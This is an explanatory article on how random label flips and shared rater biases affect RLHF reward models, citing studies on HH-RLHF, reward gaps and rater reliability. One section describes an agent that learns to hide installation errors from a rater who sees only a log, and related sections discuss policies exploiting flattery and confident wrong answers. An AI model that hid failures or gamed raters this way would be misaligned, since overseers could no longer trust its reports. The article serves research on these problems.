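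A reward model can easily distinguish some contexts, such as Hindi and English prompts. Meta's reward model favoured English answers even when the user had written in Hindi, so the CharacterFlywheel team collected extra preference pairs to correct this. On a hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team had also added examples to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the new pairs may not account for the whole drop. Still, because the two kinds of prompt are easy to distinguish, the older English labels need not have kept the new pairs from changing the scores.

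Factual errors are harder to correct through feedback. Anthropic's researchers wrote a fluent answer about American presidential elections that gives the number of electors as 270 (there are 538). Their reward models scored it much higher than an honest "I don't know". If a user corrects the number, the resulting pair may be two long texts that differ in that figure and slightly in length and tone. The label doesn't identify the figure as the reason for the choice, so training may mostly change how the model scores length and tone.

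*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines rewordings that reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers without changing what the answers mean or how humans rank them. A correction that works for one phrasing of an error may therefore fail for another.

Using pairs that differ in only one feature can make the reason for a label clear. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with the 3,000 pairs used to train an existing reward model and added about 600 pairs for each of four features, including headings with bold text and list markers. Each of these added pairs contained an answer and a copy with only that feature deleted. Another 600 pairs, in which the copy lacked one random sentence, kept the value of ordinary content stable. The researchers then set the labels to raise or lower the value of particular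 features.

Each feature had about a tenth of the pairs, the same share as the 50 corrections above. For headings and list markers, that share was enough for all 16 intended changes to appear in the scores, at roughly 0.6 to 1 standard deviation each.

The researchers had measured those changes on answers from policies that had not yet had reinforcement learning. On answers from later policies, the changes for headings mostly persisted, but those for list markers shrank to about a third of their original size on average, and one of the 16 fell below the researchers' threshold. The later answers had many headings and list markers, and the original reward model had barely lowered an answer's score when the researchers deleted its list markers but kept its headings. So even a clean correction can weaken as the policy changes, which is another reason to retrain with fresh answers.

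### Wrong labels or failed learning?

In *SEAL*, an AAAI paper, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how much human feedback a reward model fails to reproduce after training on it. They compared two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version had trained on three datasets, and the later one on those plus HH-RLHF. The researchers scored 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs with both versions and checked which answer in each pair scored higher. They also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the answers, as a second opinion on the human choices.

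| Earlier version and human choice | Later version and human choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

Training on HH-RLHF raised a reward model's agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%. The later version still preferred the rejected answer in 26% of pairs, and in 8% it had become worse. Revel and colleagues call the remaining disagreement "alignment resistance".

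Disagreement with the labels doesn't by itself show a fault in the reward model, though the name suggests one. In the headings example, the best possible fit disagrees with 10% of the labels. If a quarter of the choices in HH-RLHF were mistaken or random, even an excellent reward model would disagree with many of them.

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings give some support to the idea that the labels are wrong. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time. But that figure excludes ties, and GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers equally in 73% of all pairs. If ties are just as common among the disputed pairs, it agreed with the human in about 10% of them and with the reward model in about 17%, and only that 17% is direct evidence of a wrong label.

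Even that may be too high. The preprint, *SEAL* (2024), turned the ratings into preferences with a rule that ranks a helpful but harmful answer above an unhelpful but harmless one. More than a quarter of HH-RLHF comes from conversations in which raters tried to provoke harmful replies and judged the replies by how harmful they were, so the rule would count some of their correct labels as mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo may also share biases with the reward model, because both are language models trained on large amounts of text.

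Ambiguous pairs probably explain more of the disagreement than clear mistakes. In these pairs, the reward model gave the two answers very similar scores, and the researchers often couldn't tell them apart. In the preprint's example, someone asks about shooting at a Chinese flag. One reply suggests finding another means of self-expression, and the other tells the person to stop asking about the United States government. Neither reply is very useful. When scores are this close, a small change during training can reverse the ranking, which may explain many of the pairs that became worse.

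Other work supports this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) repeatedly found pairs that even trained annotators could not judge with confidence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In a sample of about 320 HH-RLHF pairs, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the paid raters did.

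Reward models also seem to fail to learn from some of the feedback they are trained on. When Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, partly because the tone became more positive or negative. Their reward model was also small, with 435 million parameters, but size is unlikely to be the main problem. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on all the original HH-RLHF labels, and its scores still contradicted 25% of them.

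Xu and colleagues then reversed the rejected labels and trained one policy on the original data and another on the altered data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, and the win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the reversed ones. On the Reddit summaries, where they reversed 20% of the labels, the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%. On average, the rejected labels seem to have hurt training more than they helped. This doesn't show that most of them were wrong, since reversing them also makes the data more consistent, and the LLM judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. A better test would be to have several people relabel the disputed pairs without seeing the original choice.

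The same procedure would do serious harm in the headings example. The 50 corrections are exactly the labels that contradict the reward model's scores, so reversing them would produce 50 more labels favoring headings.

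## How many random errors can a reward model tolerate?

Random errors favour no particular kind of answer, so much of their effect cancels out. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reported in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that reward models perform about as well as before until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. They measured performance by pairwise accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher. The size of the gap between the two scores also matters in training, and it starts to shrink at much lower flip rates.

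### What flips do to the reward gap

Suppose that raters who make no slips choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and that a slip then reverses each label with probability e, the flip rate. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or the rater prefers B and does:

P(label for A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Given enough labels, the reward model will predict that raters choose A 74% of the time instead of 90%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the log-odds that raters choose A, so A still scores higher, but the gap shrinks by more than half, from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

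Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the order survives:

P(label for A) − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

If e is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is positive and most labels favour the better answer. At 0.5 each label is equally likely to favour either answer, and above 0.5 most favour the worse one.

The table applies the formula to a clear preference and a close call. The last column shows roughly how many labels the close call needs for a 95% chance that most of them favour A.

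| Flip rate | Gap, clear preference (p = 0.9) | Gap, close call (p = 0.6) | Labels needed for the close call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.20 | 0.41 | 65 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.32 | 105 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.24 | 185 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.16 | 420 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

For close calls, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. Compared with error-free labels, a flip rate of 20% requires about 3 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many. Few datasets have hundreds of labels for one pair, but a reward model pools labels across pairs that it represents similarly.

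Flips also shrink large score gaps more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, no gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strongly raters prefer one answer. A disastrous answer may then score only slightly below a mediocre one.

The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning. The policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With β = 1, that factor is 9 for the clean gap of 2.20 and only 2.8 for the flipped gap of 1.05. Engineers can compensate by lowering β, but this also amplifies every other influence on the scores. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it would pick the same answers if every gap shrank without changing that order.

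Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks all answers correctly, the policy that is optimal for its scores is better than the starting model, however large or small the gaps between scores. The improvement may still be smaller than with clean labels.

### When the order is not safe

The formula applies when labels are unlimited. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) calculate how many flipped labels DPO and related methods can tolerate with a finite dataset. They assume that the training examples fall into two clusters with opposite preferences. If the clusters are well separated, errors on new examples stay rare up to a flip rate slightly below 50%. The gap below 50% is on the order of √(log N / N), where N is the number of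 pairs, so it shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. When the clusters are more spread out, tolerating the same flip rate requires far more data.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify two properties that determine how much data a Bradley-Terry model needs: the margin, meaning how lopsided the preferences are, and how well the comparisons connect the answers.

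When raters don't compare some pairs of answers directly, random flips can reverse the order of two answers even with unlimited labels, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. In an invented example, the true score of answer A is 4.4 points above that of answer X, and the true score of answer B is 4.0 points above X. Raters compare A directly with X, but they compare B only with Y, which is 2 points below B and 2 points above X. They also compare Y with X. At a flip rate of 20%, the gap between A and X shrinks to 1.34. The two gaps between B and X shrink to 0.99 each, or 1.97 in total, so B now scores higher than A. More labels on the same three comparisons wouldn't help, but comparing A directly with B would pull the scores back towards the right order.

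A network can also memorise individual wrong labels if it sees them often enough. Nishimori and colleagues trained small reward models for a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit had the higher true reward. With the standard loss, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% with clean labels to 66.2% with 30% of labels flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped. A loss designed to resist flips reached 82.2% at 30%, so training with the standard loss had left much of the information in the labels unused. Memorisation probably explains much of the difference. It should be a smaller problem for chat reward models, which commonly see each pair only once.

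Chat reward models also seem to fail first on close calls. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on seven-step preference ratings, replaced some of the ratings with random ones, and tested the results on RewardBench, a common set of test pairs. A random rating is right about as often as it is wrong, so replacing half of the ratings weakens the signal roughly as much as flipping a quarter of them.

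| Ratings replaced | Comparable flip rate | Accuracy, ordinary chat | Accuracy, hard chat | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 53.2% |

With three quarters of the ratings replaced, the reward model still ranked most ordinary chat pairs correctly but did little better than chance on the hard ones. The researchers used a single random seed, and the hard pairs in a second benchmark showed no steady decline, so the pattern is suggestive at best. When they instead moved every rating one step up or down the scale at random, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, about the same as with clean ratings. Small errors in the strength of a preference seem to matter much less than errors in its direction.

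### The gap shrinks before accuracy falls

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the reward gap and pairwise accuracy in the same experiment. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on them, using DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). All the models then scored the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu had not changed.

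According to a curve fitted to the results, the average reward gap halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, so someone who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the halved gap.

DeBERTa's result fits the formula, which puts the halving point at about 19% for a clear preference (p = 0.9) and close to 25% for a nearly even one. Gemma's result doesn't fit, because the formula's halving point is never above 25%. But the formula assumes a perfect fit, and Gemma was trained on each pair only once. The curve also rests on only five flip rates. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but two models of different designs are too few to establish this.

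The flips also came on top of errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% of the labels. If 12.5% were wrong to begin with, flipping 16.3% at random would raise the total to about 25%, which is less than the sum of the two because some flips correct a wrong label.

A reward model's rankings can also change more than its accuracy does. At a flip rate of 10%, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently than it did when trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Two training runs on identical labels would also rank some pairs differently, so the flips may not have caused all of these changes.

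At a flip rate of 50%, DeBERTa made almost no confident correct predictions, down from 39% of test pairs with the original labels. Confident wrong predictions did not become more common, so the random flips had weakened what the model learned without teaching it the opposite. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about what raters prefer, but the model's scores still tended to rise with answer length (rank correlation 0.39). When flips shrink the score gaps a model learns, other influences on the scores become relatively stronger.

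### Flipping the close calls

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. In one version of the training data, Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and in another, the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-gap pairs nearly eliminated the average reward gap, while flipping the large-gap pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean model in the first case and 23% in the second. Flipping half of all labels at random changed the ranking of 44%.

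This result is surprising. Suppose the original labels are right for 95% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones. Reversing 100 clear labels would spoil 95 right labels and correct 5 wrong ones, a net loss of 90 right labels. Reversing 100 close ones would spoil 55 and correct 45, a net loss of only 10. By this count, reversing the clear labels should have done more damage. Wu argues that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. Perhaps the remaining data can make up for a reversed clear label more easily than for a reversed close one. But the methods section doesn't identify the model that measured the gaps used to sort the pairs, so the result is hard to assess until someone repeats it.

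The test is also harsher than what tired or uncertain raters would do. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while a rater who can't tell two answers apart is closer to guessing. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) tested this milder pattern by comparing flips that became more likely as the answers got closer in quality with flips spread evenly over all pairs. At the same overall flip rate, the policies trained on the two kinds of data did not differ significantly.

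### Do the damaged scores pick worse answers?

Wu used best-of-N selection to test how the flips would affect a chat model's output. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu trained reward models at each flip rate, using the basic recipe from the DeBERTa and Gemma experiments, and used them to choose among the answers. Wu then judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels.

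By that standard, choosing answers with the clean model raised the average score by 0.335 over choosing at random. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was about zero at 50%.

The highest score still rose with N for every reward model, including the one trained at a flip rate of 50%. This has to happen, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, even if the scores are random. A rising score in best-of-N selection is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

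The experiment measures only how far the choices depart from those of a clean reward model, which people might not agree with either. DeBERTa's accuracy on the original labels was only about 67%. Both reward models were also small compared with the models of 7 to 70 billion parameters or more that developers now commonly use. Wu did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Do raters notice a wrong label?

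Wu tested how well people notice a wrong label when asked to explain their choice, adapting a psychology experiment in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a page showed the answer they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

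Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure suggests that asking raters for reasons would catch few misclicks or display errors. It is not a flip rate, because the swaps came after participants had chosen. Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected, and in 34.5% of cases the written reason fitted the participant's original choice. The page also showed only one answer, while professional annotation tools often keep both on screen, which should make a swap easier to spot.

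Wu ran a similar test on fifteen LLM judges by calmly telling them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Some needed to reread their own reasons to reject the claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply contained only a choice. Most judges also switched when Wu argued for the other answer and asked them to reconsider, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% among the thirteen models with usable data. Such errors follow the opinion in the prompt, so they are not random and need not cancel out.

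### One rater or three?

Another safeguard is to have several people label each pair. Nie and colleagues tested whether this improves Meta's reward models for AI characters. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user conversations, and their labels were used to build three training sets. The first contained only the pairs on which all three agreed, the second all three labels for every pair, including contradictory ones, and the third one randomly chosen label per pair. The table gives pairwise accuracy for the type of reward model that scores each answer separately.

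| Training labels | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of these (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The reward model trained on noisy labels performed about as well as the one trained on unanimous labels. The unanimous set left out every disputed pair, so having less data may have offset the benefit of cleaner labels. A second type of reward model, which takes both answers as input together, gave similar results.

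The noisy labels worked much less well for testing. Training improved accuracy by about 4 points on unanimous pairs, but accuracy measured on single labels changed by between −0.1 and +1.2 points. Random flips in test labels shrink the measured improvement by the same factor of 1 − 2e, so if a quarter of the labels were wrong, a real gain of 4 points would look like 2. The single-label test also included the disputed pairs, where there may have been less to learn.

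For a team with a limited budget, this suggests paying for three labels per pair in the test set and one in the training set. Nie and colleagues studied how engaging answers were, which is a matter of taste, and they warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. If two of three annotators believe the capital of Australia is Sydney, they will probably both prefer the Sydney answer to the Canberra one, and a label chosen at random from the three will then be wrong two times in three.

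### Does the claim of 30% to 40% hold?

Shen and colleagues tested reward models built from four language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained on four public datasets. When 30% of the preference labels were flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best pairwise accuracy.

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because a model that guesses is still right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. Keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, a modest loss. Keeping 79% would mean an accuracy of about 55%, which leaves only about a quarter of the original lead over chance. The lowest figure came from Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, and this model also kept the smallest share on two of the other three datasets. So the claim doesn't hold equally well for every model and dataset, even when accuracy is the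 measure, and the larger models were not consistently more robust.

Shen and colleagues saw the reward gaps shrink too, as the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, this improved a standard measure of the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results, which fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 at a flip rate of 30%. This suggests that the reward model trained on the original labels was overconfident.

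Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters, then compared its answers with the starting model's, treating a much larger reward model's judgments as correct. Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in the flip rate lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model at a flip rate of 45%, but not at 50%.

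Nishimori and colleagues found smaller drops in performance when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters using DPO. Flipping 40% of the original labels lowered its win rate against reference answers from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic's data and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback. Some of the remaining performance probably came from earlier fine-tuning on good answers, so DPO's own contribution may have shrunk more than the win rates did. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which studies flips that are more likely for some pairs than for others, reports that performance drops rapidly for DPO and a related method as the flip rate rises.

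In *PaTaRM* (2025), a standard reward model's accuracy fell to chance when half the labels were flipped, while the paper's proposed method lost much less accuracy. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about which answer raters prefer, so any accuracy above chance must come from another source, such as the underlying language model's earlier training.

Tolerance for flipped preferences also doesn't carry over to training on answers that a program can check. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurably lower scores on mathematics tests when 20% to 30% of the reference answers were wrong, and finds no safe level of error.

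The claim that a reward model can tolerate 30% to 40% flipped labels is therefore reasonable for pairwise accuracy on fairly clear pairs, provided the dataset is large and the flips are random. It is too optimistic for close calls and for estimating the size of the reward gap, and 40% is near the point where policies deteriorate quickly. An average flip rate can also mislead if errors are concentrated on one kind of answer. If raters mislabel 5% of pairs, but those include most of the pairs with a confident factual error, the reward model can learn to score such errors higher.

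## Why are systematic errors learned instead of averaged out?

Random rating errors partly cancel out, but an error that raters share biases the reward model in the same direction every time, and collecting more labels only repeats it. The training loss is computed the same way for these labels as for correct ones.

### The scores converge to quality plus bias

Suppose every answer has a true quality q, and raters unknowingly add a bias b when they judge it. The bias is positive for answers with a feature that raters overrate, such as headings, and zero for other answers. If the raters otherwise behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, then

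P(A chosen over B) = σ([q(A) + b(A)] − [q(B) + b(B)])

The reward model predicts σ(r(A) − r(B)). With unlimited comparisons, its predictions match the raters' choices on every pair when

r(answer) = q(answer) + b(answer) + a constant

and the loss is then as low as it can go. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove the general result. If raters follow this choice rule and every pair of answers has some chance of coming up, the best-fitting scores reproduce whatever preferences the choices express. The researchers also simulated a rater who liked two separate regions of a number line, and a small network trained on 32,768 simulated comparisons recovered both. Nothing in the proof requires the preferences to be sensible.

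Suppose the Canberra answer is better by 0.5, but raters score the confident Sydney answer 0.8 higher than it deserves. The gap they see is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and σ(−0.3) = 0.43, so they choose the correct answer 43% of the time. Unbiased raters would choose it 62% of the time. If those unbiased raters hit the wrong button on 20% of pairs, the correct answer would still be preferred in 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 57% of the labels.

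Both kinds of error therefore produce a 57% majority, but the shared bias produces it for the wrong answer. Adding raters makes each majority more certain:

| Raters per pair | 20% random flips: chance that the majority is right | Shared bias: chance that the majority is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 11 | 69% | 69% |
| 101 | 93% | 93% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The bias reverses the ranking only when it is larger than the true difference. If the Canberra answer were better by 2 points, a bias of 0.8 would shrink the gap to 1.2 and leave the order intact.

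Whether a bias averages out also depends on how many raters share it. If some raters are unbiased and the rest overrate the Sydney answer by 0.8, the wrong answer wins the majority once the biased group exceeds about 62% of raters. Personal quirks can cancel out, unlike a taste that most people share. For example, if half the raters overrate headings by 0.8 and half underrate them by the same amount, the correct answer still gets 61% of the labels, almost as many as with no bias.

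### Choices alone cannot separate bias from value

The comparisons determine the sum of the quality difference q and the rater bias b, but not each value separately. Raters will choose the Canberra answer 43% of the time if it is better by 0.5 and they have a bias of 0.8 against it, if it is worse by 0.3 and they have no bias, or if it is better by 2 and the bias against it is 2.3. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general property of preference data, in which a feature that merely accompanies good answers can be indistinguishable from one that makes them good, whatever the sample size.

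Researchers met the same problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this always requires a model of how behaviour relates to goals, and that no realistic model is completely right. Most programs assume that people pick the best option apart from random noise, as does the Bradley-Terry formula. For the standard models, Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions on how far real behaviour can depart from the assumption before the inferred goals become wrong.

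One alternative is to learn the raters' goals and errors together, but Skalse and Abate recount a discouraging result that Armstrong and Mindermann published in 2018. If a program learns both from a single stream of behaviour and favours simple explanations, some of the explanations available to it will always be useless. In the Canberra case, one very simple explanation is that the raters make no mistakes and want confident wrong answers.

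In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the person giving feedback can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof is for demonstrations, where the person performs a task, rather than for comparisons. It also relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

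For better-behaved cases they prove a reassuring bound. It requires log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, and c measures how strongly the behaviour depends on the reward. In their experiments on simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

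This suggests that better models of raters are worth building. But a D that looks small can still be enough to reverse a ranking. In the Canberra example, D is only about 0.08, while the reward gap is wrong by 0.8. Because the bound applies to the squared error, cutting D to a quarter of its value only halves the error the bound allows.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Careful raters can also prefer the worse outcome when they can't see everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that has installed graphics drivers, with a rater who sees only a log file. The agent can stop there, install CUDA (a software package that needs the drivers) normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages.

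The table gives the true value of each outcome, including a 1-point penalty for hiding a failure. The last column gives the outcome's apparent value to a rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure whenever the log mentions only the drivers.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA works | Both installations | 11 | 11 |
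| The agent stops after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of the two outcomes that could have produced the log, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5). A rater who knew everything would prefer the logged failure to the hidden one by 1 point and, under the Bradley-Terry formula, would choose the hidden failure 27% of the time. This rater prefers the hidden failure by 2 points and would choose it 88% of the time. A second rater with the same log and the same suspicion would be just as likely to choose it.

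If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the honest method is worth 3.5 points on average. The method that hides errors is worth only 3 but appears to the rater to be worth 4.5, so a policy trained on the rater's judgements will hide its errors. The rater's suspicion has to be above 5/6 for training to favor the honest method.

More suspicious raters create a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. To a rater with 90% suspicion, stopping appears to be worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4 points. Trying the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and the rater sees it as worth −2.5 because the log shows that the agent has hidden nothing. The policy therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation.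 They prove that if an inferior policy looks best to a rater with a partial view, and the truly best policy does not, the inferior policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same log.

The researchers also tested whether training could correct for the blind spot if the program was given exactly what the rater saw and believed. This helped in three of four small simulations, although they attribute one success to luck. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's comparisons show only the average value of those two cases. Any reward that preserves this average fits the data, including one that greatly favours suppressing errors. The correction also requires the rater's beliefs, which nobody knows for real raters.

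Chat users are often in this position. When they vote on an answer that a model based on a web search, they usually haven't read the pages the model used.

### Which mistakes do raters share?

Raters' preference for certain formats is fairly easy to measure. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, an open collection of preference data used to train many leading reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

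Answers with lists may also be better in other ways, so these gaps don't measure the bias b. The researchers therefore tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user separately. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12). Lists were an exception, as people mostly liked them even when little else differed. Whether this preference counts as an error depends on what the developer wants from the model.

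The evidence on whether people prefer answers that agree with the user is mixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. In the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. This may be because the flattery in those pairs was easier to notice. The sample rewrite opens by telling the user how right they are to ask about exercise, while an answer that shares the user's assumptions without saying so is harder to recognise as flattery.

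The evidence for confidence is less direct. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter but more confident, and the model got fewer trivia questions right. Without the length penalty, confidence stayed at its starting level. The researchers conclude that the pressure to score well had moved from length to confidence. The penalty may also have encouraged confidence directly, because qualifications make answers longer.

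Public voting sites face similar problems. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed catalogue of unreliable labels. The researchers compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight leading reward models. On 7% of pairs, all eight models scored the rejected answer higher, and on another 19%, five to seven did. Three annotators then judged 160 pairs, with the option of calling both answers good or both bad, and explained their choices. From these explanations, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability. The table shows how often each occurred in three groups of problem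 cases.

| Source | Annotators and all eight models rejected the label | Annotators called both answers bad | Annotators disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
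| Wrong or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Most of these errors are not systematic in themselves. In one mislabelled pair, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the chosen answer suggested board games again. A rater reading carelessly could have picked either answer. Pairs with two bad answers may be more dangerous. A rater who has to pick one may go by some unimportant detail, and if most raters go by the same detail, such as length, their choices add up to a bias.

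Yeh and colleagues cleaned the data by reversing the labels that all eight reward models rejected. They also removed pairs from the part of the dataset about harm if only one to three models agreed with the human. In a test on 100 prompts, judged by a GPT-4 model, Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with a version trained on the original labels. With three other training methods, the win-or-tie rate was 71% to 73%.

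The trained model's accuracy at predicting preferences also rose, from 72% to 83%, but the researchers tested each model on its own version of the test set. Reversing or removing the labels that reward models reject makes a test set easier for almost any reward model, so the 11-point rise is weak evidence that the model improved. The win rates are better evidence, although they count ties as successes.

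This cleaning method is also least likely to find the errors that matter most here. If raters and all eight reward models overrate headings, they will agree with one another, and the method will treat the mistaken label as reliable.

### Inconsistent raters may lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that the errors of people who contradict themselves share a direction and are not only random. They studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and counted how often each person gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half.

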